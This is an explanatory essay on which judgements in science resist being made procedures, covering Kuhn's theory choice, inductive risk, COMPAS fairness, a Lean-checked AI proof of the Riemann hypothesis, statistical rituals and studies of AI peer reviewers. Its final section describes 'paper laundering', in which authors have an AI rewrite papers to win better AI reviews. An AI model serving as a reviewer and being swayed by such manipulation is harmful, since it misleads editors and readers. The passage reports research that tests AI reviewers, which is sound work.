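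A program that answers "treat" to every question is perfectly consistent, but it can still be wrong. In the hospital stay example, the formula beat the doctor because its bias of 6 was smaller than the doctor's noise of 10. Anyone could check this by waiting to see when the patient went home. With a moral verdict, the hospital could measure the noise of both the committee and the machine, but it still wouldn't know how biased either was.

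Many moral decisions also depend on predictions, and the evidence about formulas applies fully to those predictions. The committee needs to know how likely the man is to die if he stays at home, and an algorithm may well estimate that better than its members can. If the estimate is 30 per cent and they had guessed 5, they have a strong reason to go back and make sure he understands the danger. The estimate doesn't settle how hard they may press a frightened man who understands the danger and still refuses.

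## Which judgements in science resist being made a procedure?

The hospital ethics committee has no outcome measure for its verdicts. Scientists can compare a theory's predictions with what happens, but Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought this wasn't enough to choose between rival theories. If it were, a computer could choose by counting correct predictions. Kuhn had written in 1962 that no proof could settle such a choice, and critics accused him of turning science into "mob psychology". He answered them in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) by describing what scientists agree on and why they can still disagree about a theory.

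### Ptolemy or Copernicus?

Kuhn names five things scientists want from a theory. An accurate theory agrees with existing experiments and observations. A consistent one contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories. A theory with broad scope explains much more than the facts it was designed for. A simple one brings order to facts that would otherwise look unrelated, and a fruitful one leads to new discoveries.

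These criteria are imprecise, and they can conflict. Sixteenth-century astronomers could choose between Ptolemy's theory, in which the sun and planets go round the earth, and Copernicus's, in which the earth and the other planets go round the sun. Copernicus's theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency clearly favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and why clouds move slowly. Which theory was simpler depended on what an astronomer wanted to simplify. Predicting where a planet would be on a given night took about as much calculation in either system. But Copernicus needed only one circle per planet, rather than Ptolemy's two, to explain in outline why planets sometimes seem to move backwards.

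Even when scientists judge two theories by accuracy alone, each theory may be more accurate about different facts. The oxygen theory of burning accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which supporters of the older phlogiston theory had barely tried to do. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, and the oxygen theory could not. Chemists had to decide which of these facts mattered more, and Kuhn argues that they could disagree without breaking any rule they all accepted. Choosing a theory therefore takes judgement even when everybody agrees about what makes a theory good.

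### Can a rule weigh the criteria?

A programmer who tried to write the missing rule would face Kuhn's objection that there are too many such rules. One scientist could count accuracy twice as heavily as simplicity and another could do the reverse, and nothing they agree on would show that either was wrong. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, raises the more alarming possibility that no acceptable rule exists.

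Okasha treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories in the order A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three criteria put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule can meet all four of these conditions: it works whatever the voters' rankings are, it follows the voters when they all agree, it lets no single voter always decide the result, and it compares two options using only how the voters rank those two.

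One way out is to let accuracy always win and use the other criteria only to break ties, but a theory that fits every observation perfectly has probably fitted the errors in the observations too. Okasha prefers the economist Amartya Sen's idea of giving the rule more information than a ranking contains. A ranking shows that one theory is simpler than another, but not by how much.

Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, replaces the rankings with grades. He suggests that an astronomer around 1600 might have given these:

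| | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very Good |

His rule compares each theory's middle grade. Both have Good in the middle, so the rule breaks the tie by looking at the other two grades. Ptolemy's are closer together, so Ptolemy wins. If simplicity counts double, each theory's simplicity grade appears twice. The two middle grades are then Good and Fair for Ptolemy and Very Good and Good for Copernicus, so Copernicus wins.

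Boyer-Kassem shows that infinitely many rules for combining grades meet a list of reasonable conditions, but only one is left when he adds a condition that limits the damage from mistaken grades. This is progress on how to combine the grades. However, he doesn't say how much weight simplicity should have, and in his example that weight decides which theory wins. The grades are also open to dispute. An astronomer who cared most about the labour of calculation would have given both theories the same grade for simplicity. Copernicus's theory would then have been worse on consistency and no better on anything else, so no choice of weights could have put it first.

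A language model could supply both the grades and the weights. Kuhn's argument doesn't rule this out or show that the model would choose badly. But the weights would come from its training, and nobody would have decided on them. Two models could also weight the criteria differently, just as two astronomers can.

It would also be risky for everyone to use the same model. If all the astronomers of 1600 had followed Boyer-Kassem's rule with equal weights, they would have stayed with Ptolemy, and nobody would have made the improvements that eventually showed Copernicus's theory to be more accurate. A better rule might assign one astronomer in ten to the losing theory, but somebody would still have to judge whether that was the right proportion.

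### How sure is sure enough?

A scientist with only one hypothesis still has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision is partly ethical. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one always carries some risk of error, and how much risk is tolerable depends on how bad the error would be. People need to be more certain that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

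A little arithmetic makes the argument exact. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, and suppose that only mistakes cost anything. Accepting the hypothesis is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false acceptance). Rejecting it is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C(false rejection). Accepting has the lower expected cost when

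*p* > C(false acceptance) / [C(false acceptance) + C(false rejection)]

Suppose tests make it 70 per cent probable that the drug is safe. If wrongly accepting that hypothesis is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for accepting it is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9, and the scientist should reject it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the scientist should accept it. Two scientists who have the same evidence and agree on the probability can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

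Scientists often leave this decision to convention. Those who test hypotheses at the 5 per cent level accept a one-in-twenty risk of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. If such a disaster would be a million times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold for going ahead is a probability of about 0.999999 that it won't happen.

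Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a very different conclusion from examples like these. He argued that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses, but should report probabilities and let each user decide how to act given what is at stake for them. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. At a probability of 0.7, the vet might reasonably go ahead, but the physician should not. A scientist may therefore mislead the physician by announcing that the hypothesis is acceptable, or the vet by announcing that it isn't. Using the strictest standard for everyone doesn't help, because it is wrong for anyone with less at stake.

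Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. In 1953 he argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his view faced serious, perhaps fatal, difficulties. For instance, physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

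Jeffrey seems right that a single verdict cannot suit every user. But even if having a degree of confidence is not an act, publishing a number is, and somebody must first decide that the estimate needs no more checking. A laboratory should check for longer if a wrong number could harm children than if it could only produce bad belt buckles. So scientists who report probabilities leave most of the ethical weighing to users, but still have to do some themselves.

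### Who sets the costs inside an algorithm?

Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, finds the same choices inside computer programs. Engineers train many programs with a loss function, a formula that assigns a penalty to each kind of error, and training reduces the total penalty. How much error they should tolerate depends on what the program is for. A program that detects people to switch on the office lights can be wrong a quarter of the time without doing much harm, but one that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to be almost perfect.

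Engineers who count all errors equally are still deciding how much each kind of error matters. Their decision sets the threshold at 0.5, which would be a terrible choice for the poisoned drug.

Johnson's main example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Part of the problem is arithmetical. Suppose that in two groups of 100 people, 60 per cent of those labelled high-risk reoffend and 20 per cent of those labelled low-risk do. The program labels 50 people high-risk in the first group and 20 in the second. The first group then contains 60 people who will not reoffend, 20 of whom are labelled high-risk. The second contains 72 such people, 8 of whom are labelled high-risk. The labels are equally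 reliable in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are three times as likely to be labelled high-risk if they are in the first group.

When groups reoffend at different rates, a program that predicts reoffending imperfectly can't be fair in all the ways that people reasonably want, so somebody has to decide which unfairness is worse. Johnson regards this as Rudner's argument in a new setting, since those who want wrong high-risk labels to be equally common across groups are saying that this mistake harms black defendants too much.

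The makers of COMPAS could give Jeffrey's reply, because the program only gives a score and a judge makes the decision. Their guide for practitioners treats the score as a first step, which people then have to interpret. Johnson answers that scores like these influence judges' rulings, so the people who design them share responsibility for the consequences of error.

With a language model, it is harder to say who decided how bad each error would be. Nobody writes down how bad it would be to wrongly call a particular drug safe. How readily the model calls a drug safe comes from its training, including the answers that human raters preferred. But users can tell the model how bad each error would be for them. The physician can say that missing a bad batch is nine times as harmful as wasting a good one, and the vet can give different figures. Jeffrey mentioned that a scientist could make a separate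 decision for each user in this way. This would be a lot of work for a person but easy for a machine.

Inductive risk is therefore a poor reason to think that machines cannot draw scientific conclusions, but it does matter who decides how much weight they give to each kind of error. The engineers may know nothing about the children or the monkeys, and the company that sells the vaccine would probably choose a low threshold.

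### Seventeen million lines

Rudner's argument is weakest in mathematics, because the conclusion of a valid proof must be true if the axioms are. People make mistakes in proofs, but a computer can now check every step. The events of autumn 2026 are therefore a good test of which judgements remain when nobody doubts that a result is correct.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned" as the main provers of theorems, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports. In October, OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof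 of the Riemann hypothesis that he had spent months finding with Claude, the company's AI model.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer among larger numbers. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis limits how much that estimate can differ from the true count.

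Alpöge's proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared a day later, describes four checks. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Several checking programs written in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of these programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. To check that the statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis, the communities relied on experts who had read it carefully.

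That last check matters because a computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong thing. If someone defined "prime" so that no number counted as prime, every claim of the form "all primes are…" would be true, and the computer would accept a proof of it. Something similar but less extreme seems to have happened with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Torres reports that three researchers compared the Lean proof with the written one and found that the two did not correspond, so checking the Lean proof did not confirm the written one.

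Leibniz admired tests that someone with no insight into a problem could carry out, and Lean comes close to what he wanted. Human checking looks slow by comparison. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

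But people could at least read Masullo's draft. Alpöge did not publish a paper, because written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Even at a page a minute for eight hours every day, which is faster than anyone reads mathematics, reading it would take almost a year and a half. The mathematician Terence Tao ranked it the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results from that day.

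### Theorems and understanding

Months before these results, Bessis argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that proving theorems is often not the hard part of mathematics. One of his own theorems, he says, was shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that a theorem of roughly that kind should exist, and finding definitions that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later helped him settle a classical conjecture. Settling it made his reputation, but he thinks he was a much better mathematician when he wrote the definitions.

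Bessis complains that mathematicians give the best jobs to people who prove the hardest theorems and give no credit for definitions. That system might have been tolerable while a hard proof was a sign of deep understanding, but it makes little sense if a machine can produce one that nobody understands.

One mathematician's account of his own work is weak evidence about mathematics in general, and Bessis admits that research isn't always like this. But his example and Alpöge's together show that mathematicians can have either proof or understanding without the other. Bessis understood his theorem before he worked out the details of a proof. With the Riemann hypothesis, the proof came first, and the Lean and Mathlib communities hope that other mathematicians will explain its ideas.

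Mathematicians can use the result for some purposes before anyone explains the proof. They had already proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and they can now drop the "if". But to use the proof's ideas on a different problem, they need to know what those ideas are. AI may be able to explain them, and a fairly good test of its explanation is whether mathematicians who read it can solve problems that the original proof did not cover, not just whether they feel they understand it.

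Some mathematicians want to reserve certain problems for people, who would solve them slowly and learn from the work. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, rejects this in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure in a few weeks with AI but refuse because they value the experience of running experiments. He argues that keeping AI away from mathematical problems that are important to the public holds back public knowledge, and that it is hard to justify paying people to work on the rest. He thinks mathematics should add to public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries.

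The comparison with cancer works well when people mainly need the answer, since a patient can benefit from a drug without knowing how it works. But Juhász's argument relied on AI producing proofs that people could read and build on. A month later, the most famous result of the year came in a form nobody could read. It added to public knowledge, because everyone can now rely on the hypothesis, but so far it has added much less to public understanding.

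A problem can also be valuable for what people learn while they fail to solve it. Juhász agrees that some problems have guided research in this way, but replies that solving them usually opens up deeper ones. That has been true in the past, when the people who solved a problem also understood the solution. It is not yet clear whether it will hold for proofs like Alpöge's.

### Which mathematics matters?

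Rudner mentions philosophers who thought that choosing a problem comes before science and is not part of its method. In mathematics, choosing problems may now be a large part of the work left to people. The Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman argues for this in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), a guest post on Aaronson's blog. He writes that mathematicians used to be able to avoid asking what their work was for, because a theorem mattered if it solved a notoriously hard problem or helped to reach a well-known goal. Now that machines can prove hard theorems on demand, difficulty no longer shows that a theorem is important.

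Braverman points out that most true theorems have no direct practical use and concludes that they are significant only because people value them. Critics accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts whenever AI improves, and he answers that moving them is a mathematician's job. He compares mathematicians to appraisers, whom nobody would blame for lowering the price of gold the same day someone invented alchemy. He accepts that AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but holds that a machine "cannot decide what matters to *us*", however capable it becomes.

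Braverman's claim that only people can decide what they value in mathematics is closer to the claim that citizens must choose their own government than to a claim about what machines can do. An AI system might predict very accurately which theorems mathematicians will admire, as a pollster might predict an election, but the prediction wouldn't replace the mathematicians' own judgement. Braverman has good grounds for this claim, but even if people alone can decide that they value understanding more than applications, it doesn't follow that they are better at finding the problems that will bring understanding. Whether a definition will lead to new discoveries is partly a matter of fact, and a machine could be better at predicting it.

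He also argues, for a practical reason, that government and industry should keep many mathematically trained people. If machines do most of society's thinking, somebody has to be able to question the results. This is a good reason to keep teaching mathematics, even if machines prove every important new theorem first.

### Could AI choose the problems?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't show whether AI can choose good problems, because Riemann posed the problem and Alpöge decided to work on it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the problem had attracted Alpöge since he was a student. By his account, he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Juhász says some mathematicians think AI is not yet good at building theories, but he warns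 that this might soon change.

Researchers could test this by training a model only on mathematics from before 1950, asking the model which questions and definitions would prove most fruitful, and comparing its answers with what happened. Like the study of New York bail decisions, this test would have missing outcomes. A question may have led nowhere after 1950 because it was a bad one or because nobody worked on it. Unlike in the bail study, though, researchers could fill in some of the gaps by having AI systems try to answer the neglected questions now.

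A test on new work would be more convincing. Mathematicians and AI systems could propose definitions anonymously, and other people could see which ones helped to solve problems that were already open. Bessis's definition passed a test of this kind when it helped him settle the conjecture. A computer could do some of the scoring by rewriting part of Mathlib with each definition and measuring how much shorter the proofs became.

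Someone would have to decide which proofs were worth shortening. Kuhn's difficulty applies here too, since one mathematician may care most about links between distant fields and another about uses in physics. A definition that helps one may not help the other. If an AI system did well on such tests, both mathematicians would be foolish to ignore its suggestions, but each would first have to tell it what they wanted mathematics to do.

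## What happens when algorithms evaluate scientific work?

Most sciences have nothing like Lean to check whether a result is correct. Researchers rely instead on statistical tests and on peer review, in which other scientists read a manuscript and advise an editor whether to publish it. Statistical testing became routine long before language models existed, and many researchers now let AI do some of the reviewing.

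### The null ritual

In *Statistical Rituals*, Gigerenzer (2018) describes a procedure he calls the null ritual, which took over psychology between 1940 and 1955 and later spread to other social sciences and medical research. A researcher always follows the same steps, whatever she is studying. She starts from a null hypothesis, usually that a treatment makes no difference, and does not say what her own hypothesis predicts. She calculates a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as hers if the null hypothesis is true. If p is below 0.05, she calls the result significant and accepts her own hypothesis.

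A result can pass this test and still probably be false. Gigerenzer's example is a die that shows a six on both of two throws. A fair die does this once in 36 tries, so p is about 0.03, and a researcher who follows the ritual will conclude that the die is loaded. But suppose somebody tests 3,600 dice, of which one in a hundred is loaded and always shows six. All 36 loaded dice will show two sixes, and so will about 99 of the 3,564 fair ones. So about 99 of the 135 dice with a significant result, or 73 per cent, are fair.

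The p-value in this example is the correct probability of rolling two sixes with a fair die, but the researcher wanted the probability that this die is fair. To work that out from the p-value, she has to judge how common loaded dice are, and the ritual has no step for doing so.

Many professionals don't notice the gap. Some wrongly believe, for example, that if p is 0.01, then 99 out of 100 repeats of the experiment would also give a significant result. In the surveys that Gigerenzer collected, 20 per cent of those who taught statistics or methods to psychologists held a belief of this kind, as did 39 per cent of other academic psychologists. Few people answered some of these surveys, and he suspects that those with better training were more likely to reply, so the true figures may be higher.

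The statisticians whose ideas went into the ritual wanted researchers to use judgement. Ronald Fisher wrote in 1956 that a scientist has no fixed level of significance but "gives his mind to each particular case in the light of his evidence". His rivals Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted researchers to weigh the two kinds of error against each other before each experiment. Textbook writers merged the two theories and left out the judgement, because they wanted an objective method that anyone could apply. In *Scientific Inference Via Statistical Rituals* (2014), Gigerenzer connects the ritual with Leibniz's dream of ending disputes by calculation.

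A fixed threshold has the advantage that researchers cannot move it after seeing their results. But choosing a threshold in advance for each question would give the same protection, and would also make researchers think about the inductive risk. Another explanation of the ritual is that researchers do not believe in it and perform it only to get published. Gigerenzer doubts this, because when the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus became editor of a journal in 1993 and asked authors to stop sending routine p-values, many insisted on keeping them. They may have worried about how editors at other journals would react, but the surveys suggest that many believed in the ritual.

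*The Displacement of Human Judgment in Science*, an article in the 2019 special issue that Davis and Scherz edited, makes a similar criticism of biomedical research. After the Human Genome Project, some commentators predicted that algorithms would find the important patterns in huge datasets and people would no longer need to propose hypotheses. The article calls the results disappointing and attributes this to a misunderstanding of how much discovery depends on human judgement and on tacit knowledge, the know-how that researchers cannot fully put into words.

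Disappointing results are weak evidence for this explanation, since diseases may be harder to understand than people had hoped. AI has also had at least one great success. AlphaFold, which learned from known protein structures to predict unknown ones, earned its makers a Nobel Prize in 2024. However, biologists had already posed that problem and worked out many structures for the system to learn from. AlphaFold shows how much an algorithm can do once people have chosen a good question, which is compatible with most of the article's claims.

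### Oracle, Surrogate, Quant and Arbiter

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes four jobs that scientists hope to give AI. An Oracle reads the literature, summarises it and suggests hypotheses. A Surrogate produces data that would be hard to collect, for instance by answering a survey in place of human participants. A Quant analyses datasets that are too large or complicated for people. An Arbiter reviews manuscripts and predicts which findings other laboratories will be able to reproduce.

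Scientists like the idea of using algorithms to evaluate scientific work because it could increase output and reduce bias. Messeri and Crockett worry that scientists who trust such tools will overestimate their own understanding, and they name three illusions of this kind.

A scientist has the *illusion of explanatory depth* if she overestimates how well she can explain something. She might conclude that she knows why a phenomenon happens because her model predicts it with 97 per cent accuracy. The network that predicted the paths of planets but implied a nonsensical law of gravity could mislead her in this way. Messeri and Crockett also cite experiments in which people who searched the internet for explanations mistook information they could look up for their own knowledge.

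The *illusion of exploratory breadth* occurs when scientists across a field believe they are exploring every hypothesis they could test, but are exploring only those that suit AI tools. Similarly, when online studies became popular in the social sciences, researchers asked people about themselves more often and measured their behaviour less, because questionnaires are easy to put online.

An AI tool reflects its training data and the choices of its builders. People under the *illusion of objectivity* think that it has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. An editor under this illusion might trust an Arbiter to be impartial.

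All three illusions are false beliefs, so AI does not create one merely by producing something that nobody understands. Mathematicians, for example, know that they don't understand the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. Messeri and Crockett argue that better models would not remove the danger, because scientists would trust them more. That seems right about explanatory depth, since a more accurate model makes it easier to confuse prediction with explanation. The argument is less convincing about breadth, because a model that could help with more kinds of hypotheses would give scientists less reason to concentrate on a few topics.

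### Are scientists asking narrower questions?

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this crowding in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it found about 311,000. Another model turned each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar topics got similar lists. This let them treat papers as points in space and measure how widely a group of papers spread out.

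Batches of AI papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70 per cent of the subfields. Scientists also engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less when it used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. They used AI mainly on topics with plenty of data. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers 46 fields up to 2024, also finds that AI-based research is concentrated in fewer topics and gets more citations, and that journals retract it more often.

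These results fit what Messeri and Crockett predicted, but they don't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Papers that share any method probably have more in common than papers that don't, so a batch of papers that used microscopes might also cover a narrower range of topics than a random batch. If scientists had kept all their old projects and added AI projects, the total range of topics could not have shrunk. Researchers would need evidence that AI projects replaced other work to show that the range has shrunk. Most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' data also predates language models, which can work with interviews and historical documents as well as tables of numbers.

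Neither study asked scientists what they believed. Some narrowing may occur without any illusion, if scientists know they are neglecting other topics and choose data-rich ones because those help their careers.

### Two committees for the same papers

Human reviewers, the baseline for judging an AI Arbiter, often disagree about which papers to accept. To test how consistent reviewers are, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5 per cent in 2014 and 50.6 per cent in 2021).

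*A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (Dougherty and Kiesler, 2026) reports that the two committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers in 2014. Since each committee rejected about 49.5 per cent of the papers the other accepted, this implies that both accepted about 22 papers and both rejected about 101. If each committee had chosen papers at random, the other would have rejected about 74 per cent of its choices, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a great deal. They agreed much more about which papers to reject, and the organisers concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

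Many tests of AI reviewers have measured how often they match human verdicts. The NeurIPS results show that this is a poor standard, because a second human committee would often disagree with the first. Such disagreement does not show that the reviewers were careless, since two careful people can read the same paper and differ on whether a new idea makes up for a weak experiment, much as Kuhn's astronomers disagreed about simplicity.

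### Rating criticisms one at a time

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, avoided this problem by rating individual criticisms instead of verdicts. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, for which the original manuscripts and human reviews were public. Three AI models, since overtaken by newer ones, reviewed the same manuscripts with access to the supplementary files and the authors' computer code. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 human and AI criticisms of papers close to their own specialities.

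The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones, then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those that mattered at all. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column of this table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Good on all three |
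|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct criticisms were important. This may be partly because the instructions limited each model to five criticisms. The human reviewers made about nine each, including minor ones, and anyone's five best points usually look better than their full list. However, when the team let a newer model make up to fifteen criticisms, an AI judge rated just as large a share of them as good. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2 at least as good as the best human in 48.6 per cent of cases, which is impressive but less decisive than 60 against 48.

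The scientists' comments show what the models were good and bad at. GPT-5.2 read the code behind one physics paper and noticed that the paper did not make clear which version of a formula the program used. The scientist who rated this criticism admitted to usually skipping the code because it takes too long to read. Claude criticised a paper on air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper included a procedure for correcting it. GPT-5.2 also criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything that outsiders would need to repeat the analysis. A physicist replied that CERN researchers keep such material within the collaboration and that nobody expects them to publish it.

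The last example is less clearly a mistake than the one before. An outsider may be right that a field should publish more. But the researchers behind one paper can't change the rules of their collaboration, and a reviewer who knew the field would not have held it against them.

### Three opinions or one?

Kim and colleagues also compared the criticisms that different reviewers made of the same paper. They paired every criticism from one reviewer with every one from another, and counted a match when both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 21 per cent of pairs from two AI models matched, compared with about 3 per cent of pairs from two people.

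These percentages are hard to compare because the AI reviews were shorter. If two people each make nine criticisms, there are 81 possible pairs, and 3 per cent of 81 is between two and three matches. If two models each make four criticisms, there are only 16 pairs, and 21 per cent of 16 is just over three matches. Assuming each criticism matched at most one other, the two people shared roughly a quarter of their points and the two models shared more than three-quarters. The difference is still large, but smaller than the gap between 3 and 21 per cent.

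Editors ask for several reviews to get different criticisms, so they learn little from a second reviewer who repeats the first. In this study, one AI reviewer made 27.1 per cent of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, and a second human reviewer made 25.8 per cent. An editor could therefore replace one of three human reviewers with an AI model and lose little variety. If the editor replaced all three, the AI reviewers would together raise only 46.3 per cent of the human reviewers' criticisms, although they would comment on most of the same parts of the paper.

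Overlap also makes averaging less useful. Suppose each reviewer gives a score with no bias and a noise of 10, so that the mean squared error is 100. Let *r* be the correlation between two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The error of the average of *n* reviewers is then

100 × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *r*]

With three independent reviewers, *r* is 0 and the error falls to 33. If *r* is 0.5, three reviewers reduce it only to 67. At that correlation, even a thousand reviewers leave an error of about 50, the same as with two independent reviewers.

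Nobody knows the true value of *r* for AI reviewers, because there is no agreed standard of a paper's quality against which to measure their errors. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. They suspect that the models share biases from similar training. But reviewers can also agree because they are right, as when a paper has a fatal flaw that every good reviewer should mention.

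Baumann and colleagues try to settle this by comparing scores with the final decisions at ICLR 2026, another AI conference. In a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper would have the higher average human score about 82 per cent of the time and the higher average AI score about 71 per cent of the time. Reviewers had submitted these AI reviews to the conference, so the committee members who made the decisions could read both kinds. The decisions followed the human scores more closely, but this does not show that the human scores were better judgements of the papers.

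Planted errors make a better test because the researcher knows the right answer. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, took 200 articles published in 2026 by leading journals and added one serious flaw in method or statistics to each. Four current models caught between 17.0 and 60.5 per cent of the flaws. When the models reviewed the original articles, one recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 per cent of them and another for all of them, so the second model's recommendations would give an editor no information.

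AI reviewers make the same points yet reach very different verdicts, probably because they differ in how many weaknesses they will accept. If so, editors should pay more attention to an AI model's criticisms than to its recommendation.

### Twenty-three thousand reviews in a day

The largest trial so far took place at the AI conference AAAI-26 in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It examined each paper in five stages, from its narrative to its correctness and significance, then criticised and revised its own draft review. Every paper also had at least two human reviews. The organisers labelled the AI review clearly and did not let it give a score or a recommendation.

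Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, AI and human. They rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The AI's biggest lead was 0.67 points, on a scale from −2 to 2, for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made too much of minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. Of the committee members, 47 per cent said that the AI had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent said that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper.

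People chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from AI, so enthusiasts and critics may both have had too much influence on the results. An author's satisfaction is also weak evidence that a review was right. Still, the committee members who valued the AI reviews had read the papers themselves, unlike most judges in such studies.

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) collected reviews by well-paid experts, which editors and authors considered unusually good, and report that AI reviews were better by every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that an AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of blind comparisons.

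Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects to both the AI judges and the editors who compared the reviews. An AI judge may prefer reviews like those it would write. The editors had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would, so they could not judge the depth of a criticism. In another study Li mentions, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. The results of such comparisons seem to depend a good deal on who judges the reviews and what they have read.

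Li also points out that no study has tested AI reviews in an ordinary journal, where authors must answer every point. Authors at AAAI-26 did not have to answer the AI. Li has seen an AI system produce more than thirty comments on one paper. Such a review takes almost no effort to produce, but answering it could take authors weeks, and many of the comments may be about trivial points.

### Rewriting a paper to please the reviewer

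Baumann and colleagues argue that no current AI system should write peer reviews, partly because authors could easily manipulate it. They took 60 papers from ICLR 2026 and gave each one, along with an AI review of it, to another AI model with a simple instruction to rewrite the paper. The model did no new experiments, and nobody checked its work. They call this paper laundering, and it costs about 25 cents a paper.

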